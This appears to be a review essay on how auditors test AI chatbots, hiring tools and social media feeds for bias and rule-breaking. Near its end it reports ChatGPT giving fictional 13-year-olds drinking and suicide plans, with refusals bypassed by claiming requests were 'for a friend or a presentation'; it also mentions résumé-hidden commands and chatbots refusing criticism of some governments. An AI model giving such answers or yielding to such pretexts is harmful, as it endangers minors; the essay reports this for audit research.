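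Five of the places restrict criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five permit it (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). According to board member Nicolas Suzor in *An Export We Don't Want*, the models were more than twice as likely to refuse for the restrictive group. An Associated Press story on ABC News, *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), reports that Anthropic's Claude wrote pamphlets criticising Donald Trump and King Charles but declined to write one about Thailand's king or China's leader.

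Someone in Brisbane gets less help with a protest against one government than against another. The user is the same in both cases, so this isn't discrimination between users.

The board couldn't assign speech laws to countries at random, and the two groups differ in many ways besides law. For instance, models may have been trained on less English-language criticism of Cambodia's leaders than of America's. Sending more prompts about the same ten places wouldn't fix this, because the claim about speech laws rests on comparing five places with five others. The board says it could not determine the cause, but suggests biases in the training data or companies' caution about legal risk.

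Researchers could test the legal explanation by describing an invented country to models and randomly varying whether its laws ban criticism of the leader. If models refused more often when the description included the ban, the ban would be the cause. Finding no difference would be less conclusive, since a model may have learned to be careful about particular real leaders.

A chatbot's answer can also depend on the language of the question. ABC News describes a study in *Nature* in which researchers asked ChatGPT whether China is a democracy. It answered that China is not generally considered one when asked in English, but that this depends on the definition when asked in Chinese.

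### A journalist's spot test

In August 2026, the French comedian Alicia C'est Tout searched Google in French for "I am alone with an Italian". Google's AI summary suggested enjoying the Italian charm while trusting her intuition. When she changed "Italian" to "Algerian", the summary gave her the number for the police within its first two sentences.

Saliou (*Face aux algériens ou aux gitans*, 2026) repeated and extended the test for the French news site Next, using Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude. She found that all three favoured, to varying degrees, the Western nationalities she tried over several African ones, and that all three presented "gitans" (Gypsies) as dangerous.

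This shows that the chatbots give such answers, but it's weaker evidence about how often they do, or whether nationality caused the difference in any one pair. If the summary gave a police number 30 per cent of the time for every nationality, a single pair of searches would still give one for the Algerian but not the Italian 21 per cent of the time (0.3 × 0.7). People also share striking results more than dull ones, so a viral video is a poor sample of all the pairs people have tried. A similar pattern in three chatbots makes chance a less plausible explanation.

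Repeating the questions would remove most of the doubt. If an auditor asked each one 20 times in new sessions and got 15 warnings for the Algerian and 3 for the Italian, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 1,000 experiments. But the result would apply only to that one sentence. To draw conclusions about nationality in general, the auditor would need to test other sentences, such as one about having dinner with an Algerian, and several nationalities in each group. A neutral version ("I am alone with a neighbour") would show whether the Algerian gets extra warnings or the Italian gets unusually few. The people who judge the answers should read them with the nationality blanked out.

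### From the model to the hiring product

Google's search summary and the Gemini chatbot are different products, even if a similar model is behind both. In hiring, the difference between what was tested and what employers use is larger. Most of the audits above sent prompts to a model through its programming interface, with the researchers' own instructions. An employer's product adds its own instructions, filters and cut-offs, and then a recruiter usually makes the decision.

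A system's configuration can change an audit's result. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) treats the whole configured system as the thing to audit. In its security example, clearly separating the résumé from the instructions in the prompt reduced the risk posed by commands hidden in résumés from about 96 per cent to below 6 per cent. Realistic context can also affect bias. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Karvonen and Marks in which simple anti-bias instructions stopped working once the prompt included realistic hiring details. Interview rates were then up to 12 percentage points higher for Black and female candidates.

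The cut-off matters because it turns a score into the decision an employer acts on. When Gaebler and colleagues counted real applicants whom GPT-3.5 rated 3 or higher as selected, selection rates were nearly equal across racial groups. A cut-off of 4 favoured white applicants, and a cut-off of 5 favoured Black and Hispanic ones, although these estimates were imprecise.

A vendor might also remove names before the model reads anything. Swapping names would then show no effect, but the product could still treat groups differently. Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious clues, and the gaps between real groups of applicants barely changed. The remaining text often still predicted race and gender.

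An outsider who tests only the model can't tell whether recruiters correct its bias or add to it, but a company can test the full hiring process. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) describes a field experiment by Jabarian and Henkel that randomized 67,056 job applications, most of them between an AI voice interviewer and a human one. People made the final decisions in both groups, and the AI interviews led to 12 per cent more job offers. That experiment compared interviewers, but a company could randomize applicants' names in the same way.

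Outside audits of actual hiring products are rare, partly because vendors sell to employers, not researchers. An auditor could send fictitious applications to employers that use a particular product, but couldn't separate the effect of the software's score from that of the recruiter's judgement. Even so, a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that Workday, a major vendor of screening software, must face class-action claims of discrimination by race, sex and age, as Gao and colleagues report.

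Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, tested eight publicly available AI platforms used to screen résumés. Some showed bias that varied with the job and with the combination of race and gender. Several others seemed fair but failed to tell relevant experience from irrelevant experience when given résumés that didn't fit the job. A system that gives everyone roughly the same score will pass any name-swap test, so an auditor should also include a clearly better and a clearly worse résumé to check whether the system can distinguish them.

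Webster also describes an outside audit by Rhea and colleagues of Humantic AI and Crystal, two commercial products that predict applicants' personalities. They found that the results could change substantially with irrelevant details such as the résumé's file format, so an auditor has to hold the format constant before attributing any difference to a name.

The largest study of a hiring product in use, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), needed data from the vendor, pymetrics, which could not veto the research. It analysed 4.2 million applications that pymetrics had screened for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants play online games, and pymetrics uses its models to decide from their play whether to recommend them.

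US regulators look more closely when an employer selects one group at less than four-fifths the rate of the most-selected group. Across all jobs, pymetrics recommended 52.5 per cent of Black applicants and 58.3 per cent of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is above that threshold. But opposite gaps can also cancel out in this average, for example if a tool favours Black applicants for warehouse jobs and white applicants for finance jobs.

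Bommasani and colleagues analysed each position separately and found that 10.6 per cent of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants fell below the four-fifths threshold, even after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction. About a quarter of applications from Black applicants went to these positions. If pymetrics had recommended Black and Asian applicants at the same rate as the most-favoured group, 40,000 more of their applications would have advanced, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026).

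Swapping names would have found none of this, because applicants never gave pymetrics their names. The vendor's data does show large differences in who got recommended, but nobody assigned anything at random, so it can't show which features of the games produced those differences or whether they had anything to do with the job. The data was also missing race for about 60 per cent of applicants.

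## Do recommendation feeds favour some content, and do synthetic accounts see what people see?

Unlike a hiring model, which evaluates a finished application, a recommendation feed keeps responding to what an account does. An auditor therefore has to decide how each account will behave as well as who it will appear to be. Much of the disagreement about feed audits is over that choice of behaviour.

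### TikTok before the 2024 election

*Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether TikTok treated Democrats and Republicans alike. The researchers chose TikTok because an algorithm picks almost everything in its main feed, For You, and users have little control over it. Each week from 30 April to early November 2024, they created 21 new accounts, each on its own phone. They used fake GPS coordinates and their own servers to make the phones appear to be in New York, Texas or Georgia. In each state, three accounts started with Democratic videos and three with Republican ones. The remaining three, all in Georgia, started with neither.

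In the first stage, called conditioning, an account watched up to 50 recent videos from each of eight channels supporting one party, for a minute each. After a 24-hour pause, it spent the rest of the week on the For You feed, watching ten videos an hour for up to ten seconds each, regardless of topic. At the end of the week, the researchers wiped the phone and began again with a new account.

The accounts received 284,093 recommended videos over 27 weeks. Three language models classified the videos by political stance using their transcripts. The results are based on only the 26 per cent of recommendations that had a transcript. Students watched a sample of the other videos and found that fewer were political, but that the partisan mix was similar.

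A video counted as favouring a party if it praised that party or attacked the other. Republican accounts received about 11.5 per cent more content favouring their own side than Democratic accounts did, and Democratic accounts received about 7.5 per cent more content favouring the other side than Republican accounts did. These figures are evidently percentage points, since they add up to 19, close to the overall skew of 0.2 (20 points) that the paper reports.

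Most of the difference came from attacks. Videos attacking their own party made up 14.2 per cent of what Democratic accounts received and 5.8 per cent of what Republican accounts received. Praise for the opposing party was rare for both, at 2.9 and 2.3 per cent.

Ibrahim and colleagues found that popularity did not explain the gap. If Republican videos attracted more likes, a feed that promotes popular videos would favour them even if it ignored party. To test this, they simulated feeds that picked videos in proportion to their likes, shares, comments, follower counts and similar measures. (The paper gives the number of simulations as 48 in one place and 39 in another.) Every simulated feed leaned less Republican than the real one, and many leaned Democratic. Even on the combination of measures most favourable to Republican videos, their lead would have had to be 9.4 times as large to explain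 the result.

This makes popularity an unlikely explanation, at least as measured by publicly available numbers. TikTok doesn't publish how long people watch each video, which its algorithm may also use. The simulations used only videos the accounts had already received, so they can't show whether Republican videos were more plentiful on TikTok. Ibrahim and colleagues accept that their data can't identify the mechanism.

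They also asked 1,008 American TikTok users how their feeds had changed since March 2024. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to report a shift towards their own party's content, and to describe the political content as positive. The researchers read this as a sign that real users had experienced what the audit measured. The survey is weak support for that because the respondents came from an online panel, 55 per cent of them were Republicans, and they answered from memory. The questions also covered a 12-month period that included Donald Trump's election victory, which could have made Republicans' feeds more positive regardless of the algorithm.

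### Unequal channels and lost runs

The audit compares accounts that watched Democratic channels with accounts that watched Republican ones. The researchers matched the channels on followers and likes, but the two sets still differed in more than party. Eight of the 12 Democratic channels belonged to people in public office, while the Republican channels tended to belong to independent creators.

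Suppose TikTok groups users by the type of creator they watch. It might show people who watch a senator's speeches more speeches and news reports, while showing people who watch an angry commentator more angry commentators, whose videos are more reliably partisan. The Republican accounts would then receive more partisan content even if TikTok ignored party. To separate the two explanations, an auditor could add a group of accounts that watches Democratic commentators and another that watches Republican officeholders.

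The Republican channels also leaned more towards attacks than the Democratic ones, but the difference was not significant. This difference seems to matter less, because the share of attacks an account watched during conditioning did not predict the share it received later.

*Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives* reports 567 attempted runs, of which 323 were usable. Some runs failed because TikTok suspended accounts it had identified as bots, and others because the phones assigned to Texas lost their internet connection for part of the summer, when nobody was there to fix it. The outage affected Democratic and Republican accounts alike, so it shouldn't bias the comparison between them. The suspensions could bias it if TikTok suspended accounts in one group more often, or if the accounts it suspended in one group were unusual.

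To keep exposure equal, the researchers paired accounts from opposite parties in the same state and week, and cut both records to the length of the shorter one. They dropped any pair in which either account had watched fewer than 150 videos. They had preregistered a threshold of 500 but lowered it because they had overestimated how many videos the accounts would watch. Neither step can correct for accounts that TikTok removed.

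Still, the lost runs would have to look very different from the others to overturn the result. They make up 43 per cent of the total, so they would need a gap of about 15 points in the opposite direction to cancel an 11.5-point gap in the usable runs. The gap was also significant in all three states. The unequal channels are a more serious problem because they affected every run. The audit is good evidence that these two sets of channels led to differently skewed feeds, but weaker evidence that party was the reason.

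### A different result a year later

A later TikTok audit, *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, 2026), found the opposite lean. It ran 68 accounts in September 2025 and January 2026, 20 of them assigned an interest in US politics. The language model GPT-4.1 classified each video by whether it matched the account's assigned interest. The account watched, liked and bookmarked matching videos and skipped the rest.

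On US politics, the recommendations drifted towards left-leaning videos. On vaccines and climate change, the feed moved away from the disputed topic and towards cooking, which the researchers had included as a neutral comparison.

Pecher and colleagues suggest that events in the United States may explain the leftward drift. Their method also differed from Ibrahim and colleagues' because they built each account's interests through TikTok's search function and then kept reinforcing them with likes. Their result is also less certain than the 2024 one because they used so few accounts on each topic. Both audits could be right about their own periods, in which case neither describes a lasting property of TikTok.

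### Scripted accounts and real viewers

TikTok objected that the 2024 audit did not reflect how real people use the app. An account that watches every video for ten seconds gives the platform almost no sign of the user's preferences. Real people linger on some videos and swipe past others, and the feed adapts. Democrats who swipe past attacks on their party may soon receive fewer of them than the synthetic accounts did, while those who watch in outrage may receive more.

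Both groups of accounts followed the same script during the second stage, so this objection doesn't invalidate the comparison. But it limits what we can infer about real users' feeds from the size of the gap.

Scripted accounts also leave open how much of a feed's slant is due to the algorithm. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) describes a common criticism that recommendation algorithms largely reflect preferences learned from users. On this view, an auditor who finds partisan videos in a feed can't blame the algorithm without knowing what people would have watched anyway.

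Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, designed an experiment to answer that criticism. From the desktop browsing records of 87,988 Americans, they took 125 sequences of 120 YouTube videos that people had watched. Of these, 32 came from people who watched centrist news and 93 from people who watched a lot of far-right content. The researchers oversampled the second group because such viewers are rare.

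For each sequence, four accounts watched the same first 60 videos, which gave YouTube the same information about all four. One account then went on to watch the person's real next 60 videos. The other three followed the recommendations by a fixed rule. One always took the top video in the sidebar, one picked at random from the sidebar, and one picked at random from the homepage. The researchers scored every video's partisanship by its channel and calculated:

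preference = partisanship of the person's own videos − partisanship of the recommended videos

A positive number means the person chose more partisan videos than the recommendations alone would have supplied. The average was positive for all three rules. The gap was small for centrist viewers and grew with the amount of far-right content in the person's history.

In another experiment, accounts replayed a far-right viewer's history and then switched to a centrist's. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 centrist videos. A few still appeared on the homepage after 90, and they took longer to disappear for accounts with a longer far-right history.

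Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that what people watch on YouTube mostly reflects their own preferences, and that the recommendations have a moderating influence if they have any. They limit this conclusion to the period since 2019, when YouTube changed its algorithm to reduce what it called borderline content. This is strong evidence against the idea that accepting YouTube's recommendations leads viewers to extremes.

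It is weaker evidence about what people would watch without an algorithm. The real histories came from people using YouTube with its recommendations switched on, so YouTube had presumably suggested some of the videos in them. The "preference" in the formula therefore already includes some of the algorithm's past influence. The accounts also replayed several months of viewing in two or three days, and the researchers can't rule out that the speed affected YouTube's response.

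The design works on YouTube because viewers search and click, which leaves a record of choices to replay. It would be harder to use on TikTok, where viewers of the For You feed mostly decide how long to watch each video it shows them.

### Accounts run by language models

Replaying histories makes an account's viewing realistic, but a replayed account can't react to posts that the original person never saw. In their audit of X, Morosini and colleagues had a language model react to each post as it appeared. They based their 14 personas on US census data and the Pew Research Center's classification of American voters. An account's instructions might describe a Black woman in her twenties in Tennessee with a bachelor's degree and left-wing views who dislikes the Democratic Party. GPT-4o received these instructions with the text of every post and decided whether to like the post, follow its author,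 open the replies or ignore it.

The aim was to separate how an account behaves from who it appears to be. Most audits change both together. If an auditor creates an older conservative account and a younger progressive one, and each likes different posts, a difference between their feeds could come from their ages or from their likes. Morosini and colleagues define the quantity they want as the "policy-conditional signal response":

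Δ(s₁, s₀) = E[Y | S = s₁, π] − E[Y | S = s₀, π]

Here Y is the outcome, such as the percentage of toxic posts in an account's feed. S is the signal that X can observe, which takes the values s₀ and s₁, and π is the policy, the rule by which the account reacts to posts. E is the average over all the feeds that could have resulted. If accounts run by the same progressive persona receive 5 per cent toxic posts when their stated age is 25 and 6 per cent when it is 55, the signal response is one percentage point.

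X got the account's age from the birth date entered at registration. The researchers expected it to infer gender from the display name and location from the internet address. They changed only these signals, not the persona's instructions, so an account with a stated age of 70 might still react to posts like a 35-year-old. Its feed therefore doesn't show what older people see.

The researchers planned to use 1,120 accounts but could deploy only 826. These browsed X from 5 to 28 November 2024, during and just after the presidential election. Each account was scheduled for eight ten-minute sessions a day, four on X's algorithmic For You feed and four on its Following feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first.

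The accounts' behaviour was more varied than a script's, but hardly anyone uses X the way they did. In 243,259 decisions, the model opened the replies 57.1 per cent of the time, ignored the post 37.1 per cent and liked it 5.8 per cent. It followed an author just 13 times. The model also judged each post separately, with no memory of earlier ones, so seeing many posts on a subject couldn't make it more or less likely to engage with the next.

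The accounts' odd habits are less of a problem for the randomized comparison than they might seem. Accounts with the same persona shared them, and the four groups reacted to nearly the same proportion of posts (between 62.5 and 63.7 per cent). The comparison only requires that accounts behave the same way across groups and are active enough for X to personalize their feeds. But X might respond differently to a stated age when the account behaves like an ordinary person, and no experiment with these accounts can rule that out.

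Averaged across personas, the signals had little effect. A higher stated age raised the share of toxic posts by 0.80 percentage points, and a more urban location lowered the share of polarizing posts by 1.60 points, but these were the two results that lost significance after correction for multiple testing. Gender had no significant effect on any outcome. The evidence that the signals matter comes from the joint tests, which found that the effects differed between personas.

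The outcome in these tests was the share of For You posts of a given kind minus the share in the Following feed, calculated for each account and day. Subtracting the Following share removes some noise, but that feed may also depend on the signals. Before the experiment began, the model chose whom to follow from a page of accounts that X suggested. If X suggested different accounts to users who appeared older, both feeds would change, and the subtraction could hide part of the effect.

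### Two feeds drawn from different posts

The audit's most striking numbers come from a separate comparison between the two feeds themselves:

| Type of post | Share of Following feed | Relative change in For You feed | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | +14.4% to +69.7% |
| Polarizing | 14.0% | +32.3% | +23.7% to +41.6% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | +15.8% to +31.9% |
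| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% | +9.1% to +19.8% |
| By authors with many followers | 64.5% | +3.4% | −6.1% to +16.7% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1% | −14.6% to +2.1% |

The changes are relative, so the 39.2 per cent increase in toxic posts raises their share of the feed from 3.9 to about 5.4 per cent. The fall in left-leaning posts is not statistically significant.

The averages combine personas with very different results. The For You feed contained 80.3 per cent more toxic posts than the Following feed for left-leaning personas, but showed no significant change for right-leaning ones. Right-leaning posts increased by similar amounts for both groups, at 22.3 and 24.5 per cent. Left-leaning posts fell by 17.0 per cent for right-leaning personas and hardly changed for left-leaning ones. The sizes of these differences are uncertain because there were only eight left-leaning and six right-leaning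 personas.

These figures don't come from random assignment. Every account browsed both feeds, so differences between accounts can't explain the results. But the feeds differ in two ways: For You ranks posts by algorithm and includes posts from people the account doesn't follow.

An invented example shows how much the second difference could matter. Suppose 15 per cent of posts from followed accounts lean right, compared with 22 per cent of posts from everyone else. A feed that draws half its posts at random from each source will contain 18.5 per cent right-leaning posts. That is 23 per cent more than the Following feed, about the same as the real result, even though this feed doesn't rank posts by politics or anything else.

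Morosini and colleagues acknowledge that their ratio measures the full effect of switching feeds, not the effect of ranking alone. The full effect is what matters to a user choosing a feed, but it is less useful for judging whether X's ranking favours the right. There is some evidence that the wider pool contributes. Efstratiou and colleagues cite an audit by Ye, Luceri and Ferrara, who ran 120 synthetic accounts on X during the same election and found that right-leaning accounts gained most from being shown to people who didn't follow them.

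One way to separate the two is to look only at posts from followed accounts and see which ones the algorithm moves up. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) did something close to this with data from volunteers on Twitter (now X). For far-left participants, the algorithm raised the visibility of far-left friends by 21.8 per cent (confidence interval 5.0 to 42.6). It seemed to lower the visibility of right-leaning friends by 11.2 per cent, though this could be due to chance. The algorithm therefore gave left-wing users more of what they already agreed with, which is not what Morosini and colleagues found for their left-leaning personas. The studies differ in date, pool and whether they used real people, and it isn't clear which difference explains the disagreement.

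### What real users of X see

Several teams have used real people to compare algorithmic and chronological feeds. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) collected both feeds for the same users at the same time and asked how each post made them feel. People tended to feel better about their own political group and worse about the other one after reading posts the algorithm had chosen than after reading posts from the chronological feed.

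Efstratiou and colleagues reanalysed these data, which cover 806 Americans in February 2023. Right-leaning accounts gained more visibility in the algorithmic feed than left-leaning ones, whether the reader was a Democrat, a Republican or an independent. Elon Musk, who had bought Twitter the previous autumn, gained the most. In a sample balanced between left and right, he appeared in 94 people's chronological feeds and 179 people's algorithmic ones.

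The advantage for right-leaning accounts disappeared once Efstratiou and colleagues controlled for how agitating an account's posts were, whether Musk had replied to or shared them, and whether the account was verified. They suggest that the algorithm rewarded agitating posts and Musk's attention rather than conservative politics. That is plausible, but Musk may have chosen whom to reply to partly because of their politics. If so, controlling for his attention also removes part of the effect of politics.

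These studies compare feeds, so they share the problem of the different pools, and they can't show whether the algorithm changes anyone's opinions. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, according to Nature Asia. Some users started on the chronological feed and others on the algorithmic one, so the researchers could study the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off.

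Switching on X's algorithmic feed made people use X more and moved some of their opinions to the right. They became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Trump unacceptable. Switching the feed off had no comparable effect. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) notes in its review of the experiment that neither change affected which party people supported or how they felt about the other side.

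The asymmetry probably arose because people who switched to the algorithmic feed began following conservative activists and kept following them after switching back. The researchers collected participants' feeds through a browser extension and found that the algorithm showed more conservative posts, more posts by political activists, and fewer posts from traditional news outlets.

Comparisons using real users in 2023 and language-model accounts in late 2024 both found more right-leaning content in the algorithmic feed. The synthetic accounts' unusual behaviour is therefore unlikely to have produced the slant. This agreement doesn't confirm the size of the effect, since the studies measured different things at different times.

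They also broadly agree about hostile content. Milli and colleagues found more posts attacking the other side in the algorithmic feed, and Morosini and colleagues found more toxic or polarizing posts. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement* (August 2026) gives some support to the finding that left-leaning users are more exposed to this content. According to IT之家 (2026), a Chinese technology news site, 715 American users let the researchers collect both of their feeds and answered questions about their values. The algorithm tended to show people posts that conflicted with those values, apparently because people reply to posts that annoy them. The effect was greater for Democrats, according to the headline of Bonk's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (2026).

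The studies of real users and of synthetic accounts can't confirm each other's findings on demographic signals, because none of these real-user studies varied a person's apparent age or gender. Gauthier and colleagues randomized which feed people used, while Morosini and colleagues randomized the age, gender and location of synthetic accounts. The evidence that X's response to these signals depends on the persona therefore comes only from synthetic accounts.

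X has also changed since these experiments. MediaPost's *X: Fixed Coding Glitch May Make App Less Of A 'Battleground'* (2026) reports that in July 2026 X fixed a fault that may have filled people's feeds with too many posts from accounts they didn't follow. In August, X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, said the platform had adjusted its algorithm and cut recommendations of enraging posts to about a tenth, according to IT之家. If these changes had the intended effect, the figures for toxic and right-leaning posts may now be too high.

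The most recent audit with synthetic accounts ended before both announcements. In *Comparing Algorithmic Curation Across Social Media Platforms Using Sock Puppet Agents*, Caki (2026) collected 350,327 posts from X, Bluesky and Truth Social between December 2025 and May 2026. For accounts with no stated interests, the feed was 20.7 per cent political on X, 35.5 per cent on Bluesky and 78.5 per cent on Truth Social. X's feed started somewhat right of centre but changed the most in response to the account's persona. For every persona, Bluesky's feed leaned strongly left and Truth Social's leaned right. People with similar views tend to gather on the same platform, so much of this difference may come from what users post rather than from the algorithm.

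### New accounts and established ones

Almost all synthetic accounts are new, unlike those of most real users. The TikTok accounts in the 2024 audit lasted a week, and those on X lasted at most 24 days. When a platform has little data on an account's behaviour, it may rely more on the account's age, location and gender. If so, audits of new accounts will overstate how much these signals affect what someone who has used the platform for years sees.

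Morosini and colleagues could check how quickly the feeds settled. On the first day, the For You feed contained 21.7 per cent fewer left-leaning posts than the Following feed and 48.4 per cent more polarizing ones. Over the whole first week, it contained 6.2 per cent fewer left-leaning posts and 32.8 per cent more polarizing ones, and these differences barely changed afterwards. A one-day audit would have found a significant suppression of left-leaning posts that mostly faded within a week. The later stability is reassuring about the following fortnight, but it is little evidence of what a five-year-old account would see.

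The experiment with real users suggests one way an account's age could matter. An established user's Following feed includes people the algorithm introduced, so comparing the user's two feeds will understate the algorithm's influence over the years. The language-model accounts could hardly have shown this effect, because they followed only 13 people in total after the experiment started.

An auditor could narrow the gap by combining the designs. Hosseinmardi and colleagues gave new YouTube accounts a real person's viewing history before the experiment began. An auditor could do the same with pairs of accounts that differ only in stated age, giving one pair no history, another a month's and a third a year's. If the effect of age shrinks as the history grows, the results from new accounts don't apply to most users. If the effect stays the same, the newness of synthetic accounts matters much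 less than critics fear.

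## Can an audit show that a platform breaks its own rules or manipulates its users?

A compliance audit checks whether a system follows a rule, such as a law, a company policy or a promise in an advertisement, whereas a discrimination audit compares how a system treats two groups. The compliance auditor has to define a violation precisely enough that two people reading the same output would usually agree whether it is one, and then estimate how often violations occur.

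How much evidence it takes to show that a platform breaks its own rules depends on the rule. If a company promises that its chatbot never advises children on mixing drugs, one answer giving a child that advice proves the promise false, but it is almost no help in estimating how often this happens. If an audit finds 12 violations in 200 independent trials, the estimated rate is 6 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 3.5 to 10 per cent. If it finds none in 200, the true rate could still be up to about 1.5 per cent, the 95 per cent upper limit given by the rule of three.

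OpenAI says ChatGPT has safeguards designed to reduce teenagers' exposure to content about self-harm, violence and eating disorders (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). An answer containing such content doesn't refute this claim, because teenagers might have seen more of it without the safeguards. To test the claim, an auditor has to send the same prompts from teenagers' and adults' accounts and compare the answers.

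Other rules depend on why a platform showed something. Article 28(2) of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) forbids platforms to show ads based on profiling to users they know "with reasonable certainty" to be minors. A make-up ad in a 16-year-old girl's feed doesn't prove a violation, since TikTok might have shown it to everyone. The auditor has to show that she got more make-up ads than other minors because of her interest in make-up.

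### Advertising to minors on TikTok

*The DSA's Blind Spot* (Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues, 2026), the KInIT audit mentioned earlier, tested that ban in December 2025. It used four pairs of accounts, each matching a minor aged 16 or 17 with an adult aged 20 or 21 of the same gender and with the same interest (beauty, fitness, gaming or politics). The date of birth given at registration was the only sign of age, and all traffic went through German internet addresses so that EU law applied.

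On the first day, each account searched for its topic, then watched, liked and bookmarked the matching videos. For the next ten days, it browsed the For You feed for an hour a day, engaging with matching videos and skipping the rest. The two accounts in each pair ran at the same time.

A model that can read images then checked three frames from each video for three kinds of advertising. Advertisers buy formal ads from TikTok, which labels them automatically. Disclosed ads are promotional videos that a creator or brand has labelled using TikTok's tool. Undisclosed ads are promotional videos with no label. The model performed poorly on the politics accounts, whose feeds had filled with AI-generated satire and Pakistani politics, so the researchers dropped that pair. The other six accounts received 7,095 videos, including 1,346 ads.

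Solarova and colleagues measured profiling as the share of an account's ads that matched its interest, minus the share of ads on that topic among accounts of the same age group with other interests. The table combines disclosed and undisclosed ads as "creator ads" because TikTok isn't paid to show either.

| Account | Formal ads matching its interest | Baseline | Creator ads matching its interest | Baseline |
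| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beauty, minor | 1 of 21 (5%) | 29% | 136 of 148 (92%) | 6% |
| Beauty, adult | 2 of 6 (33%) | 17% | 154 of 240 (64%) | 4% |
| Fitness, minor | None received | 4% | 40 of 45 (89%) | 5% |
| Fitness, adult | 58 of 301 (19%) | 9% | 214 of 233 (92%) | 25% |
| Gaming, minor | 3 of 7 (43%) | 10% | 41 of 44 (93%) | 0% |
| Gaming, adult | 49 of 208 (24%) | 9% | 82 of 93 (88%) | 1% |

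Formal ads made up about 1 per cent of the minors' videos and 11 per cent of the adults', although in the beauty pair the minor received more formal ads than the adult. Solarova and colleagues found no consistent profiling in the minors' formal ads and concluded that TikTok complies with Article 28(2).

That conclusion rests on 28 ads. The gaming minor's three matches out of seven are statistically significant by the paper's own test, but the researchers considered them too few to support an inference. An exact test, which suits such small counts better, gives a p-value of about 0.08. An auditor would need roughly 90 independent ads in each group to detect profiling as strong as the adult gamer's (24 per cent against 9). The audit is decent evidence that TikTok shows some minors very few formal ads, but it can't establish that TikTok doesn't profile them.

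The creator ads matched the minors' interests far more closely, with profiling effects of 84 to 93 percentage points. With only three pairs of accounts, the three interests can be reshuffled in six ways, so a permutation test can't give a p-value below 1/6. But the effect is very large in all six accounts, and unsurprising, since the accounts had spent ten days liking videos on these topics.

Solarova and colleagues also point out that these effects are five to eight times as large as those for adults' formal ads. But TikTok delivers formal ads through its advertising system, while creator ads are ordinary videos distributed by the recommendation algorithm, which shows beauty fans beauty videos whether or not anyone paid for them. A more informative baseline would be the share of non-commercial videos shown to the same account that matched its interest. If about 90 per cent of those were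 also about beauty, TikTok was personalizing everything and not singling out the commercial videos.

Either way, minors receive a lot of personalized advertising that the ban doesn't cover. The DSA counts something as an advertisement only if the platform is paid to promote it, so a video doesn't count when a cosmetics brand pays an influencer instead of TikTok. Undisclosed ads made up over a fifth of the beauty minor's feed, and TikTok could show them all without breaking Article 28(2). Other EU laws prohibit hidden marketing, but according to Solarova and colleagues, none specifically requires platforms to detect it or to stop profiling minors when delivering it. They propose defining advertisements by commercial purpose, requiring platforms to find and label undisclosed ones, and extending the profiling ban to all advertisements.

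TikTok's policy does require creators to label such videos, but only 14 of the minors' 237 creator ads had a label. The creators are the ones breaking that rule. According to its help pages, TikTok flags commercial videos by signs such as discount codes and brand mentions, yet the researchers found unlabeled videos with thousands of views that openly mentioned a brand partnership. But an outsider can't see the payments, so some of the "undisclosed ads" may not be ads. A teenager praising a mascara she bought herself can look just like one whom the manufacturer paid.

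### Accounts posing as teenagers

*Fake Friend* (2025) reports a test of ChatGPT by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. Its researchers registered three accounts as fictional 13-year-olds: Bridget, who was depressed; Sophie, who was fixated on losing weight; and Brad, who wanted to impress his friends with drink and drugs. They sent 20 prepared prompts from each account in a conversation of up to two hours. Within two minutes of Brad's registration, ChatGPT had given him a personalized plan for getting drunk. It gave Bridget a suicide plan after 65 minutes. When ChatGPT refused a request, the researchers could usually get an answer by claiming that it was for a friend or a presentation.

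They then sent each of the 60 prompts 20 times through OpenAI's programming interface, labelled the 1,200 replies by hand, and judged 638 of them (53 per cent) harmful. The prompts went straight to the model and not through an account registered to a 13-year-old, although some of them mentioned that age. The figure therefore doesn't measure how often ChatGPT fails teenagers, though it is often taken that way.

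The figure is also less precise than it looks, because the 1,200 replies came from only 60 prompts. If replies to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.5, the 95 per cent interval would run from 44 to 62 per cent. That interval also assumes the 60 prompts were a random sample, but the researchers wrote them to be risky. The result therefore shows that harmful answers were easy to get, but it doesn't measure how often teenagers got them.

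OpenAI responded that it was still working to improve the chatbot, according to The Business Standard's *New report reveals ChatGPT's alarming responses to teens on sensitive issues*. The test used GPT-4o, and OpenAI has since released several generations of models, so the rate could now be very different.

The group also found that ChatGPT didn't verify ages or ask for evidence of a parent's consent. OpenAI's terms require users under 18 to have a parent's permission, but this obligation is on the user, so OpenAI doesn't break it by failing to check. To show that OpenAI broke its own rules, an auditor would need a rule that binds the company.

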